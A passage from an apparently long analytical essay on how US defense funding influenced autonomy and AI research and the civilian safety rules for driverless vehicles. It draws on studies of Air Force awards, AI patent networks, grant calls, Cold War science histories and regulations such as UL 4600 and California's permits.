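| Military contract outside the program | About 17% | +11.4 percentage points | No positive effect |
| Venture capital investment | About 7% | +12 points | No positive effect |
| At least one patent | About 11% | +8.9 points | No positive effect |
| A highly original patent | About 4% | +7 points | No positive effect |
| Another award from the same program | Not given here | No effect | Increase |

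If 100 companies barely won an open award and 100 barely lost, about 12 more of the winners would raise venture capital. Conventional awards mainly helped companies win more conventional awards. This was also true before the open competitions began, so the difference is not simply that conventional projects needed more time.

The comparison between winners and losers is very convincing. The comparison between open and conventional competitions is weaker because companies chose which kind to enter. Open applicants were younger and more often came from places like Silicon Valley. Howell and colleagues tested whether this explained the difference in results, and found that open awards also worked for companies that had earlier applied to conventional competitions. Conventional calls also produced more patents when they were vaguer, so openness itself probably had some effect. One of the economists,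 Jason Rathje, worked for the Air Force, and Sabrina Howell held an unpaid government post for the research, but their method left little room for favorable judgments.

It is harder to say whether the effect was on civilian technology. The study's best-known example is Anduril, which makes autonomous military aircraft. Its first federal contract was an open award in 2019, and by 2023 it had won at least $756 million in military contracts. Anduril already had venture capital before the award, so the program cannot be credited with creating it. Venture capital for a company like Anduril would also count as commercial success in these data, even though its customers are armed forces. Open awards may draw companies with civilian products toward military buyers as much as they bring military technology into civilian use.

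### What this suggests for robots

A funder of robotics research can specify the goal, the method, both or neither. DARPA set a schedule of demonstrations for the Autonomous Land Vehicle, but in the desert races it set only the goal. In the Robotics Challenge, it set the tasks and supplied some of the robots. In an open Air Force call, applicants choose both the goal and the method.

The Air Force results suggest giving applicants more freedom in what they propose, at least where companies know about useful technology that the military does not. That fits drones, cameras and batteries, which already have civilian buyers. Howell and colleagues found larger relative effects among companies outside the defense sector, and think this openness suits technology that is modular and widely used.

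The evidence on open calls applies much less well to walking robots. An open call works partly because a company can adapt something it is already making for private customers, and in 2003 nobody was selling legged robots to carry loads. The awards were also small and the follow-up lasted only a few years, while Marc Raibert's laboratory and company worked on legs for decades before Spot went on sale. The Air Force paid winners in advance in both kinds of competition, so it did not test prizes against contracts. The results are therefore better evidence against over-specifying a robot than for holding prize races.

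### Following influence through patents

Economists can study artificial intelligence more directly through patents. Evgenidis, Fasianos and Papapanagiotou (2025), in *Can Public R&D Drive AI Innovation?*, trained software on 2,064 hand-labeled patents to identify AI patents in Europe, then assigned them to the regions where their inventors lived. Their instrument for public research spending combined national defense research budgets with each region's earlier mix of industries. They found that 10 percent more public research spending leads to 2.7 percent more AI patents per person.

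This estimate is closer to autonomy than the studies of whole industries, because about half of the AI patents in the training set dealt with computer vision, and the definition of AI also covered planning and control. But it covers public research of every kind. The regions around Paris, Munich and Stockholm produced 31 percent of the patents, and they also have large defense, car or telecommunications companies. A military buildup could help such regions through orders and hiring as well as research grants.

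Counting patents treats a trivial one and a vital one alike. Iori, Martinelli and Mina (2021), in *The direction of technical change in AI and the trajectory effects*, tried to measure how much later technology passed through each invention. They took 114,670 American AI patents granted between 1976 and 2019 and linked them by citations into a network that runs from the oldest to the newest. Each patent's score is the number of paths through it:

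paths through a patent = (paths leading to it) × (paths leading from it)

Suppose patent P cites three early patents. Two later patents cite P, and two more cite each of those. P has 3 × 4 = 12 paths but only two citations. Patent Q cites one early patent, and ten later patents cite Q, but no patents cite those ten. Q has ten citations but only 1 × 10 = 10 paths. By this measure P has more influence, because other inventors kept building on the patents that followed it.

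About 3 percent of the patents had direct government funding, and the Defense Department was the largest identified source. It supported 46 percent of the patents that acknowledged federal money, and the Army, Navy and Air Force held most of the government-owned patents. On average, government-funded patents had 224 percent more paths through them, or a little over three times as many, as other patents in the same field and at the same stage.

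The advantage of government-funded patents shrank as the field matured. Iori and colleagues dated each patent by counting the steps in the longest chain of citations leading to it. They estimated that a government-funded patent at the start of the network had about seven times as many paths as a comparable private one. The ratio fell to 3.7 after 10 steps and about 2 after 20, and the advantage disappeared after about 31. This matches the history of the robotaxi, where DARPA's funding mattered most before Google began investing.

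Government funding explains very little of the difference in influence between patents, because the ratio of three is small compared with the spread in the data. Path counts multiply along a chain, so they differ enormously between patents, and the whole network has about 3.2 × 10¹⁹ paths. After accounting for field, stage and funding, a patent one standard deviation above expectation still had about 1,500 times the expected number of paths.

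### Where the patent evidence breaks down

Agencies might have picked promising inventions, so as one further check, Iori and colleagues matched each government-funded patent with a private one from a similar technical class and stage. The effect became somewhat larger. But matching can only balance recorded characteristics, and patent databases don't include a program manager's hunch that an idea was good.

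They also used an instrumental variable, the number of defense-related patents in the same technical classes a year earlier. The result is impossible to believe. The coefficient on government funding is 45.9, and because the outcome is a logarithm, the implied ratio is

e^45.9 ≈ 9 × 10¹⁹

For these estimates to be correct, government funding would have to multiply a patent's paths by more than the number of paths in the entire network. Even after the correction for imprecision that the economists apply to their main result, the multiplier is about 2 × 10¹⁷. The economists say the estimates broadly confirm their findings, but only the sign of the estimates supports them.

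The instrument probably affects a patent's influence by some route other than the patent's own funding. For example, technical classes with many defense patents may be ones where inventors build long chains of work. The instrumental-variable ratio then magnifies the error. If the instrument raises the chance of government funding by one percentage point, and raises the logarithm of the path count by 0.46 for an unrelated reason, dividing 0.46 by 0.01 gives a spurious effect of 46.

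Ordinary citation counts give the opposite result. In the matched and instrumental-variable tests, government funding generally reduced the number of citations a patent received. Iori and colleagues argue that citation counts miss long-run influence. Their example is two 1980s patents, by AT&T and IBM, that brought probabilistic methods into speech recognition. Each received fewer than 200 citations in thirty years, although modern voice assistants descend from them.

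That point about citations is fair, but it doesn't show that path counts are right. A modest patent can score very highly on path counts because it sits in a crowded part of the network, and speech recognition is the most crowded part of this one. If government-funded patents are less popular by one measure and more influential by another, the finding depends heavily on which measure a reader trusts. *The direction of technical change in AI and the trajectory effects* also appears to have remained a working paper since 2021.

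The measure is also limited as evidence that the Navy steered the field, because it does not show how the field would have developed without Navy funding. Even if many later patents trace back to a Navy invention, inventors might have gone in the same direction from a different starting point.

Gazzani, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *The Public Origins of American Innovation*, studied the whole economy using records of more than seven million American patents. They grouped them by who funded the research and who owned the patent. Publicly funded, privately owned patents, such as a university's patent on federally funded research, made up only 2 percent of the total between 1950 and 2015 but accounted for about 20 percent of medium-term fluctuations in productivity and output growth.

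Changes in the number of publicly funded patents were associated with about a fifth of later fluctuations in the economy. This does not mean that these patents produced a fifth of all growth, or that each was worth ten times as much as a private one. Gazzani and colleagues estimate that the return on publicly funded innovation is perhaps twice that of private innovation. They describe their estimates as correlations, although they control for past growth, share prices, research spending and many other factors.

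The Defense Department funded more of the patents with a public interest than any other agency. The patents it funded had a weaker link to later growth than those funded by the civilian agencies for medicine, basic science, energy and space, but the link was still statistically significant, which is a little more encouraging than the defense result from Fieldhouse and Mertens. Ownership may partly explain the weaker link. Government-owned patents showed no significant average link to growth, and the Defense Department owned nearly all the patents it funded in 1950, but only about 20 percent by 2015. If private ownership helps inventions spread, Carnegie Mellon's freedom to publish and the race teams' right to keep their inventions may have mattered as much as the amount of DARPA's funding.

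### A study that could isolate autonomy

None of these studies measures autonomy technology separately. Their averages include aerospace, medicine, speech recognition and silver paint, and defense money might affect driverless cars quite differently.

The quickest improvement would be to reuse the Air Force data. Researchers could pick out the proposals for drones, sensors, navigation and robots, then compare narrow winners and losers within that group. They would need to separate civilian sales from military ones, and follow the companies for ten or fifteen years. They would also need a lot of proposals. With the usual statistical standards, the number of companies required on each side of the cutoff is about

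n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

If 11 percent of losing applicants and 21 percent of winners obtain a patent, a study needs about 207 applicants in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the 5 percent significance level. DARPA's 2007 race had only 11 teams with development money, so a single contest of that size could not supply enough.

Small companies after 2003 are also the wrong place to look for the origins of the field, which lie in university laboratories of the 1980s. For those, researchers could use sudden changes in DARPA's budget, such as the start of Strategic Computing, the cancellation of the Autonomous Land Vehicle and the start of Demo II. Some laboratories depended on DARPA much more than others. If Sₗ is the share of laboratory l's budget that came from defense agencies in 1983, and Dₜ is national defense spending on autonomous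 vehicles in year t, the regression would be

yₗₜ = β(Sₗ × Dₜ) + aₗ + bₜ + eₗₜ

A positive β would mean that the laboratories most dependent on defense money gained more when it arrived and lost more when it stopped. The kind of influence the study could detect would depend on the choice of y. To measure whether the money sped up research, researchers could record when each laboratory's vehicle first drove a fixed distance on an ordinary road without a person taking over. To measure whether it changed the direction of research, they could classify each laboratory's papers by problem, such as open country, highways or city traffic, and see whether the mix changed with the funder. They could also track doctoral students' later jobs to see whether the effect reached companies.

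To compare laboratories that won DARPA's money with those that lost the competition for it, researchers would have to reconstruct laboratory budgets from forty years ago. The archives probably exist, but the sample would be a few dozen laboratories at most. The comparison would also understate any benefit that spread from one laboratory to another, so researchers would have to trace which laboratories hired DARPA-funded students or used their software.

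## What funding calls, interviews and archives show about the direction of research

Defense money could have changed what researchers worked on even if it made little difference to when driverless cars arrived. The patent studies could not show where a field would have gone without the money. Grant announcements, interviews and old letters give more direct evidence of the choices people made, although the people who produced them often had a reason to slant them.

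### What the grant calls asked for

Widder and colleagues, who argue that defense agencies draw academics into military aims, studied the calls in which agencies invite proposals. They downloaded 46,175 calls from a public US government database, narrowed these to the 9,292 from the Defense Department, and kept only the PDFs, which left 7,187 documents from late 2007 to late 2023. They used software to search the text, sort it into 40 topics, and group calls with nearly identical titles to follow each program from year to year. They then picked documents to read closely.

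Many of these funding calls were officially for basic research, which is not supposed to aim at a particular product. A 2024 call for a faculty fellowship invited "blue sky" proposals but required a connection to "long-term national security needs". In a call to historically Black colleges, the Army Research Office suggested that work on lidar could support "field artillery targeting". Officials also often praised a method, named the flaw that kept it from working in realistic conditions, and offered money to fix it, a practice Widder and colleagues call the "one small problem" caveat.

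In a 2010 funding call, DARPA sought a camera for unmanned ground vehicles that could recognize actions, such as a person leaving a building, and predict what would happen next. In a 2021 call, it sought ground vehicles, ships and drone swarms that could cope with events their designers had not foreseen. A robotaxi company would also want both abilities, so a call's military purpose does not mean that civilian funders would have supported different research.

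The study has other limits. Widder and colleagues did not count how often battlefield language appears, and they chose which DARPA calls to discuss partly because those calls mentioned battlefield use. They did not compare those calls with ones from civilian agencies, which have their own demands for relevance. The calls also do not show which projects won money or what the researchers then did.

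### Who followed whom

Agencies also borrowed from researchers, so Widder and colleagues describe the relationship as "mutual enlistment", in which each side recruits the other to its agenda. Officials started writing about generative adversarial networks, in which two neural networks compete, soon after academics popularized them. In one social science program, the term "belief formation" became "belief propagation", the name of an algorithm that was popular at the time.

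The history of deep learning shows that defense agencies could have little influence on the direction of research. In 2017 and 2018 defense officials complained of its "crippling fragility", and several funding calls barred applicants from using it. Researchers kept working on it with plenty of money from technology companies, and by about 2020 the officials had changed their minds. In a call that year, sixteen years after the Defense Department's first race for driverless vehicles, they cited the "success of autonomous cars on US roads" to argue for military research on machine learning. Widder and colleagues object that driverless cars were still in limited trials at the time.

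### Physicists and their patrons

American physicists in the 1950s had far fewer alternatives. The historian David Kaiser describes Paul Forman's finding that US funding for basic physics grew 25-fold in the fifteen years from the eve of the Second World War. Defense-related agencies supplied 96 percent of it in 1949. The civilian National Science Foundation opened in 1950, yet the defense share had risen to 98 percent by 1954. (These figures include the Atomic Energy Commission, a nominally civilian agency that ran the nuclear weapons complex.)

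Forman argued in 1987 that defense money changed physics itself. According to La Vie des idées (2022), he thought physicists had turned from understanding nature to technical feats and "gadgets", while Daniel Kevles insisted that they kept control of their own intellectual program. In *Cold war and hot physics*, Kevles describes a field that flourished and became more diverse under defense funding. Particle physics grew along with microelectronics, which had much more obvious military uses.

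*Device Physics vis-à-vis Fundamental Physics in Cold War America* (2006) challenges Forman on quantum electronics, the field behind the laser and a favorite example for his side. It examines the physicist Marlan Scully, who pursued foundational questions alongside applied work, and finds that each helped advance the other. Physics Today's *Cold War science* (2016) reports Benjamin Wilson's argument that nonlinear optics, the study of how very intense light interacts with matter, grew out of hopes in the early 1960s of shooting down missiles with lasers. Forman could cite that origin in support of his view, while Kevles could cite what physicists made of the field, including the green laser pointer.

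Neither historian can say what American physics would have looked like with civilian money, and 2 percent of the budget is too little for a good comparison. Wolfe, in *Defending Cold War Science*, accepts that most military money came with conditions but finds that historians who only "follow the money" leave too much out. American leaders also wanted to promote the free world by displaying open, independent science, and an official who funded physics for that purpose could achieve it by leaving physicists alone.

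### The Navy and the ocean

The same argument has come up again over oceanography. In *Science on a Mission*, a review of the historian Naomi Oreskes's book of the same name, Watkins and Ohnesorge identify six kinds of influence in her case studies of Navy funding. The most direct was on which questions scientists studied. Sonar operators had trouble with the layer where ocean temperature changes sharply, so the Navy paid for research on it, which led to an important model of deep circulation. Marine biology got much less attention. According to Science News' *A new book explores how military funding shaped the science of oceanography*, sea life was not a priority when a scientist proposed in 1965 to look for giant squid with the Navy-funded submersible Alvin.

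The Navy helped pay for the evidence behind plate tectonics, but scientists could not freely discuss classified seafloor data, and Oreskes thinks this secrecy slowed acceptance of the theory. Some mapmakers got around the rules by publishing blurred maps.

Melbourne Briscoe, an oceanographer who took Navy money and later worked for the Office of Naval Research, rejects most of this. He says the office's managers had instructions to find the best people and let them do what they wanted. In the early 1970s, after the office had funded his group, he came across a document describing the "military relevance" of their work. None of that description had been in the group's proposal, and officials had made it up.

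If that was common, some of the battlefield language in the grant calls may be a formality written for the officials' superiors. But Briscoe is defending his former employer, and Oreskes argues that oceanographers "painted their projects white" by playing down military motives after the fact. Briscoe's experience is also a poor guide to DARPA in the 1980s, when a program manager set a schedule for the Autonomous Land Vehicle that vision researchers thought was too demanding.

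### Steering without giving orders

Briscoe's best point is that no agency can fund everything, so choosing broad areas is not the same as directing research. This is true for individual researchers but not for the field as a whole, because a funder can change the mix of research without changing anyone's mind, by paying for some proposals and turning down others.

Suppose a defense agency supplies a share s of all robotics funding and spends it only on off-road driving, while other funders spend a share p of their money on that topic. Off-road driving then receives

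s + (1 − s)p

of the total. If p is 20 percent and the defense share is 42 percent, off-road work gets about 54 percent of the money. With a defense share of 98 percent, as in physics in 1954, it gets more than 98 percent. Every researcher could honestly report having worked on a topic of their own choosing.

The 42 percent figure comes from a presentation Carnegie Mellon gave in March 2023. Widder and colleagues add that only two universities receive more defense money. Carnegie Mellon staff have tried to set ethical limits on military work. In the School of Computer Science's debates about such work, Crusher, the six-wheeled off-road vehicle, counted as "non-weapons" research because the university had not mounted a weapon on it. Two of the three researchers behind the grant-call study have connections to Carnegie Mellon, so they know the university, but they are not neutral observers,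 and their thanks to it for its "enthusiastic institutional support for the military" are plainly sarcastic.

In practice, the formula overstates the effect, because no defense agency spends everything on one topic and civilian funders may withdraw from topics that defense agencies fund. Briscoe recalls that the National Science Foundation, short of money in the 1950s, decided not to pay for anything the Navy was already funding. If civilian funders stopped funding off-road driving, the topic's share in the example would drop from 54 to 42 percent.

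### Yearly scores in language research

Funders can also change how a field judges success. Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues (2023), in *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*, interviewed 26 researchers in natural language processing. Senior academics remembered a small community funded by "patient money" from DARPA, which came with no required results. The standard, which one recalled as "Oh my God it does that?", was whether a demonstration on a toy problem impressed other researchers.

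DARPA then pushed the field toward shared tests. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) describes the usual arrangement, called the common task framework, in which competitors enroll to solve the same problem with the same training data and a referee scores their answers. According to *More than Marketing?* (2024), the framework was attractive because researchers no longer had to wait for an occasional evaluation. They could try a change, measure it, keep it if the score went up, and try another.

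The interviewees disagreed about whether this was good for them. Some said it "really brought people together" and got rid of elegant methods that did not work. Others missed DARPA's willingness to fund risky work and blamed the new regime for the neglect of neural networks until 2011. Both groups could be right. Suppose one method reliably adds two points to a system's score every year, while another has a 40 percent chance of adding 40 points after five years and adds nothing before then. Over five years the second adds more on average, 16 points against 10, but it would fail the first four annual reviews.

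*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) discusses a later version of the complaint. Koch and Peterson argue that benchmarks favored deep learning, whose scores rise reliably with more data and computing, and so helped push several other methods out of the field around 2014. If they are right, the benchmark testing that DARPA had promoted strongly influenced research, first holding neural networks back and later helping them become dominant, though probably no one at the Pentagon planned this.

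It is less clear how much DARPA caused the shift to shared tests. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) credits the agency with the authority and money to make them the norm from the late 1980s, but notes that a doctoral student had outlined many of the principles by 1959. IBM was developing the same approach in the 1980s and supplied data. The interviewees' memories also differ from the documents. Many placed the change in the late 1990s or early 2000s, and one credited Anthony Tether, who became DARPA's director in 2001 and wanted to "run these metrics every year". Tether may have tightened a policy that was already fifteen years old. The interview sample is small, and participants recommended one another, so it is better evidence of how researchers experienced the change than of who caused it.

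### Were the driving races a benchmark?

Tether was also the director who held the driving races. The races had a common task, enrolled competitors and a referee. Their public results replaced demonstrations that each laboratory staged for itself, a change DARPA had already made in language research and Tether now brought to robotics.

But the races gave competitors no shared set of driving data, and teams could not rerun them. A language researcher could score a new idea the same afternoon, while a racing team could get at most three official results in 44 months, each on a different course. The races showed whether a whole vehicle worked, but they were a poor way to find out which part was responsible. DARPA's off-road learning program, which gave every team the same robot, was much closer to the language tests.

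Driving got its own shared data later, in 2012, when researchers in Karlsruhe and Chicago released KITTI, a set of camera and lidar recordings from German roads with scored tasks such as finding cars and pedestrians. The Karlsruhe group had put a car in the final of DARPA's 2007 race, and the recordings used a Velodyne lidar, so the races played some part in KITTI. But robot contests did not depend on defense money. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (2025) counts RoboCup, an annual robot soccer tournament that began in 1997, as a benchmark.

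### The Air Force's machine tool

The best-known claim that military funding decided between competing designs concerns machine tools, which cut metal parts. In *Forces of Production*, a history first published in 1984, Noble (2011) argues that politics and power determined how factories automated these tools. In 1946 and 1947 General Electric developed record-playback, in which a skilled machinist makes the first part and the machine records and repeats the movements. The Air Force instead backed numerical control, in which a programmer describes the part mathematically and a computer turns the description into cutting instructions.

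In *Social Choice in Machine Design*, Noble puts military spending on the development of numerical control alone at $62 million and says the technology was too expensive for small firms. The Air Force then created the market for it. Noble argues that record-playback was just as promising but lost because it left machinists in control of production.

The Air Force also had a technical reason to prefer numerical control, unrelated to disciplining workers. A computer-guided cutter of that period approximated a curve with short straight moves. To stay within a distance e of a curve of radius r, each move can be at most about √(8re) long. A quarter circle with a radius of 100 millimeters and a tolerance of 0.01 millimeters therefore takes 56 moves of 2.8 millimeters. The panels of a fast aircraft curve in more than one direction and need far more moves. Machinists would have struggled to carve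 the first panel accurately enough for a recorder to copy.

In a 1984 letter to The New York Review of Books, a businessman in the trade raised another objection, claiming that about 90 percent of numerically controlled machines were in small job shops, where an experienced machinist usually ran them. James Fallows, who had reviewed the book, replied with a 1983 survey that contradicted this figure. Plants with more than a hundred employees had 60 percent of these machines. But they also had 60 percent of all machine tools, so smaller plants had adopted numerical control at about the same rate as large ones. This weakens the view that the technology mainly served big bureaucracies, although prices had fallen a long way by then.

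Hamilton (1997) offers a rough British comparison, describing four projects in the mid-1950s to build automatic controllers for machine tools. The companies abandoned all four when the expected market did not appear. This fits Noble's claim that American numerical control needed the Air Force as a customer in its early years, but it does not show that record-playback would have won without Air Force support. Noble also lacked important Air Force records, which had been destroyed before he began his research.

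### Driving off-road without a map

The closest parallel to numerical control in autonomy is DARPA's long interest in vehicles that can cross unfamiliar ground without a detailed map. An army needs such vehicles because it cannot send camera cars to survey enemy territory first. The desert races were a partial exception because they provided route files and maps, but the off-road programs before and after them fit this pattern.

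On Forman's reading, this drew talented people away from work on driving in civilian streets. Some evidence also supports Kevles's reading. Carnegie Mellon's Navlab II, which Demo II helped fund, and the Nvidia system that grew out of DARPA's DAVE project both drove on public highways, where their builders applied methods from the defense projects to different terrain.

Noble's argument applies less well to self-driving cars. The main alternative to a car that carries all its own sensors was a road with magnets or cables in it, and a civilian department gave that idea a generous trial before dropping it. The Air Force had paid for numerical control and then made sure it had buyers. No military secured buyers for robotaxis, so civilian companies could ignore anything their customers did not need.

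Companies mostly ignored the defense interest in driving on unmapped ground. Waymo maps its streets before it carries passengers on them. Tesla and Wayve depend much less on detailed maps, but for a commercial reason, because people who buy a car expect to drive it anywhere. Even commercial machines that work off-road use ground that has been surveyed or recorded in advance. Driverless mining trucks follow planned routes around a surveyed site, and self-steering tractors follow satellite-guided lines across a field whose boundaries the farmer has already recorded.

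## Where safety rules for autonomous machines came from

Defense agencies paid for much of the early research on driverless vehicles, but civilian bodies wrote the current rules on when these vehicles may carry the public. The four most important American ones are below.

| Rule | First issued | Written by | Legal force | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels of driving automation | January 2014 | A committee of SAE International, an engineers' association | Voluntary | Last revised April 2021 |
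| UL 4600, on safety cases | April 2020 | Underwriters Laboratories (UL), with the company Edge Case Research | Voluntary | Third edition, March 2023 |
| California's vehicle permits | 2014 | The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | Binding | Rewritten in April |
| Federal crash reporting | June 2021 | The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) | Binding | Amended in 2025; renewal of the data collection requested |

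### The levels of driving automation

The SAE levels run from 0, where a person does all the driving, to 5, where the vehicle can drive itself anywhere a person could. At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but a person has to supervise it constantly. At level 3, the person can stop watching but must take over when the car alerts them. A level 4 car never needs its passenger to take over, though it works only within set limits, such as one city in good weather. Waymo's robotaxis are at level 4.

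The levels of driving automation began as an attempt to clear up confusion over terms. Germany's highway research institute had published a classification in 2012, partly to help lawyers work out who was liable for a crash, and NHTSA published another in 2013. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to On-Road Motor Vehicle Automated Driving* (2014) gave detailed definitions only for the top three levels. Its revision, *J3016* (2016), clarified the lower levels and credited lessons from two carmaker-led research consortia, one European and one American, supported by the European Union and NHTSA. NHTSA then dropped its own levels in favor of SAE's. SAE has maintained the levels jointly with ISO, the international standards body, since 2018. ISO's catalog lists ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021) as due for revision.

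The general idea of ranking machines by how much they leave for the human to do has an older military source. In 1978, with funding from the Office of Naval Research, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of MIT set out ten levels of automation in a report on undersea robots. But by 2012 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, was recommending that the department stop trying to define levels of autonomy and look instead at how people and machines share a particular job. A civilian committee published six levels eighteen months later, which it would not have done if it had been following the Pentagon's thinking at the time.

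### Safety cases and UL 4600

Test driving alone cannot show that a car is safe enough. If a car drives m miles without a crash, and crashes happen at random, we can be 95 percent confident that its crash rate is below about 3/m. After 50,000 miles without a crash, we can therefore rule out only rates worse than about one crash per 17,000 miles. American drivers have a crash that police record about once every 500,000 miles, and a fatal one about once every 85 million. Showing that a car matches the fatal crash rate would take about 255 million miles without a death, and after a big software update, those miles might no longer be evidence of how safe the car is.

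UL 4600 asks a company for a safety case. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) defines this as "a structured argument, supported by evidence" that a system is safe for a particular use in a specified environment. For example, a company might claim that its robotaxi will yield to pedestrians at night on the streets it has mapped. It would divide the claim into parts, such as detecting people, predicting their movements and braking in time, and attach test results to each. If an assessor found no results for people in dark clothing, the evidence would not fully support the claim.

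Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon professor who was then chief technology officer of Edge Case Research, led the drafting. "We're not standardizing the product," he told Mobility Engineering in *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. According to Underwriters Laboratories, the standard has no pass/fail criteria for safety and does not cover acceptable levels of risk. A regulator could therefore still refuse to license a car with an excellent safety case.

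Safety rules for autonomous machines came from insurers and industry rather than from military requirements. UL began in 1894 with backing from fire insurers worried about electric lighting. Safety cases developed largely in British industry, and Britain extended them to offshore oil after the Piper Alpha platform fire killed 167 people in 1988. Britain's defense ministry also requires them from its suppliers.

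### Permits and crash reports

California's legislature gave the DMV authority over driverless vehicles in 2012, as California Insider's *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* recounts. Google had lobbied for that law and an earlier one in Nevada because it wanted its cars to have a clear legal status. The rules therefore came partly from a company that expected to be bound by them.

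A manufacturer needs separate permission to test with a driver, to test without one, and to offer the vehicles to the public. Under the rules the DMV adopted on April 28, 2026, most vehicles must complete 50,000 miles of testing for each level of driverless authorization, according to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Heavy trucks, which California previously barred, need 500,000. By the calculation above, neither distance could prove a vehicle as safe as a human driver. But Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) reports that the state has also tightened its framework for safety cases, so binding rules now include a technique that UL 4600 offered as a voluntary standard.

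NHTSA's crash reporting began with an order to 108 companies in June 2021. The agency wanted to "quickly identify safety issues that could emerge" in automated vehicles, according to FreightWaves' *Daimler, Navistar, Volvo ordered to report autonomous truck crashes*. Companies now have five days to report a crash that kills someone, sends someone to a hospital, sets off an air bag, or involves a pedestrian or cyclist. For vehicles at levels 3 to 5 of SAE's voluntary classification, they must also report any crash that requires a vehicle to be towed.

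The law firm Ballard Spahr (2023) notes that NHTSA used the reports to encourage several voluntary recalls, although companies dispute whether recall law covers prototypes they are still testing. In *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the agency asked for another three years of data collection. The request is for a "reinstatement", so the paperwork approval behind the order had evidently lapsed.

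Regulators used both permit and crash-reporting rules against Cruise, a General Motors company, after an accident in San Francisco in October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. The DMV suspended Cruise's permits that month. NHTSA later fined the company $1.5 million for leaving the dragging out of its crash reports.

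### Emergency stops in the DARPA races

DARPA had to write its own safety rules in 2004 because it was about to send heavy vehicles into the desert with nobody on board. Each vehicle carried a radio receiver that accepted two stop commands. "Pause" halted the vehicle but left its engine running so it could continue later, and "disable" shut it down for good. People nearby could also press a button on the outside to stop it. At 25 miles per hour, a vehicle needs about 18 meters to stop if the radio and brakes take half a second to respond and it then slows by 5 meters per second every second.

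Teams also had to qualify. In 2005 DARPA reviewed videos, visited teams at their home sites, and then ran the semifinalists through a closed course with gates, parked cars and a tunnel that blocked GPS. In 2007 the qualifying tests included merging into a stream of cars driven by professionals. No document connects California's staged permits to DARPA's rules. The two are a little alike, but the state's permits also resemble the learner's permit and driving test required of human drivers.

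DARPA's radio stop suited an empty desert, where a stationary vehicle is safe, but it suits city streets less well because a robotaxi that stops dead may block a fire engine. Under civilian rules, a driverless car should instead reach what SAE calls a minimal risk condition, often by pulling over. Cruise's car was attempting this when it dragged the pedestrian, and DARPA's cruder rule would have done less harm there. DARPA had borrowed the idea from industry, since factories had emergency stop buttons long before the races.

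### Robustness testing at Carnegie Mellon

The best evidence of a defense contribution to UL 4600 is the career of Koopman, its main author. In the 1990s DARPA funded Ballista, a project in which he and his colleagues tested software by feeding it bad data. They listed ordinary and peculiar values for each input to a function, such as a negative file size or an address that pointed nowhere, and tried every combination across the inputs. A function with three inputs and ten values for each got 1,000 tests. They tested 15 operating system versions from ten vendors, and between 10 and 23 percent of the tests produced a failure.

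The Defense Department's test office later paid Carnegie Mellon to test robots in a similar way. A robot's software consists of many programs that exchange messages, so the testers altered those messages. They might change one to report an obstacle at an impossible distance, then check whether the vehicle broke its speed limit. Over five years they tested 17 systems, including commercial ones, and found hundreds of bugs.

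Koopman and Michael Wagner, who both worked on the robot tests, founded Edge Case Research. They and two others also wrote a paper on the approach behind UL 4600 (Koopman, Ferrell and colleagues, 2019). So defense money helped train people who later wrote a civilian standard, much as it had trained engineers whom Google hired.

The textual link is weaker. The 2019 paper cites MIL-STD-882E, the Pentagon's system safety standard, alongside civilian aviation guidance. The citation shows that the group knew the military standard, but not that they took anything from it. UL 4600 also doesn't depend on Ballista's method, since robustness tests are only one kind of evidence that a company can put into a safety case. Koopman might have written much the same standard with a civilian grant, although he would have had fewer robot failures to learn from.

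### Proofs, explanations and monitors

DARPA has also run programs specifically to make software trustworthy. The one with the clearest commercial use is High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems, which started in 2012. Its researchers used formal verification, which means mathematically proving that a program meets its specification for every possible input. They rebuilt the software for a small quadcopter and an unmanned Boeing helicopter around seL4, an operating system kernel that isolates programs from one another. DARPA then gave professional hackers access to the helicopter's camera software, and they could not reach the flight controls from there.

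The Chinese carmaker NIO has since built seL4 into the operating system of its cars. DARPA deserves only part of the credit, because an Australian research institute had finished the original proof in 2009. The proof can guarantee that a hacked music player will not reach the brakes, but it doesn't cover whether the car will recognize a child.

DARPA money also helped expose security flaws in cars. In 2013 Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek, two security researchers with a DARPA grant, took control of a Ford and a Toyota through a socket inside the car. Two years later they did the same to a Jeep from miles away, and Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles. In 2020 a United Nations body that sets vehicle standards adopted rules on car cybersecurity. These events fit very well with the provisional account that defense money funded the testing and civilian bodies imposed the requirements.

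The Explainable AI program, which ran from 2017 to 2021, had less effect on rules. One of its teams, at Boston University, explained image recognition by covering random parts of a picture and recording how the network's confidence changed. If the score for "pedestrian" averages 0.8 when a certain patch is visible and 0.3 when it is hidden, that patch strongly affects the result. Another team, at Berkeley, collected driving videos with written reasons for the car's actions, such as slowing because the light was red. Academics later used these to train driving models that describe their own decisions. Nvidia's Alpamayo also produces written reasons, but the similarity doesn't prove that it grew out of this work.

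The legal demand for explanations did not come from DARPA. In April 2016, four months before DARPA invited proposals for research on explainable AI, the European Union adopted a data protection law that entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in some automated decisions.

DARPA's Assured Autonomy program, announced in 2017, dealt with machines that contain neural networks. One approach was to calculate limits on what a network can do. Suppose a tiny network steers by the amount 2x − y, where x is always between 0.4 and 0.6 and y between 0.1 and 0.3. Its output must then lie between 0.5 and 1.1, so there is no need to test every case. Real networks have millions of such steps, and the calculated limits quickly become too wide to be useful. The program therefore also developed monitors that detect when a camera image is unlike anything in the training data and hand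 control to a simpler system. Boeing tried this on an airplane taxiing along a runway. Researchers use the software tools, and Europe's aviation regulator has studied similar methods, but American road regulators do not require them.

### The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

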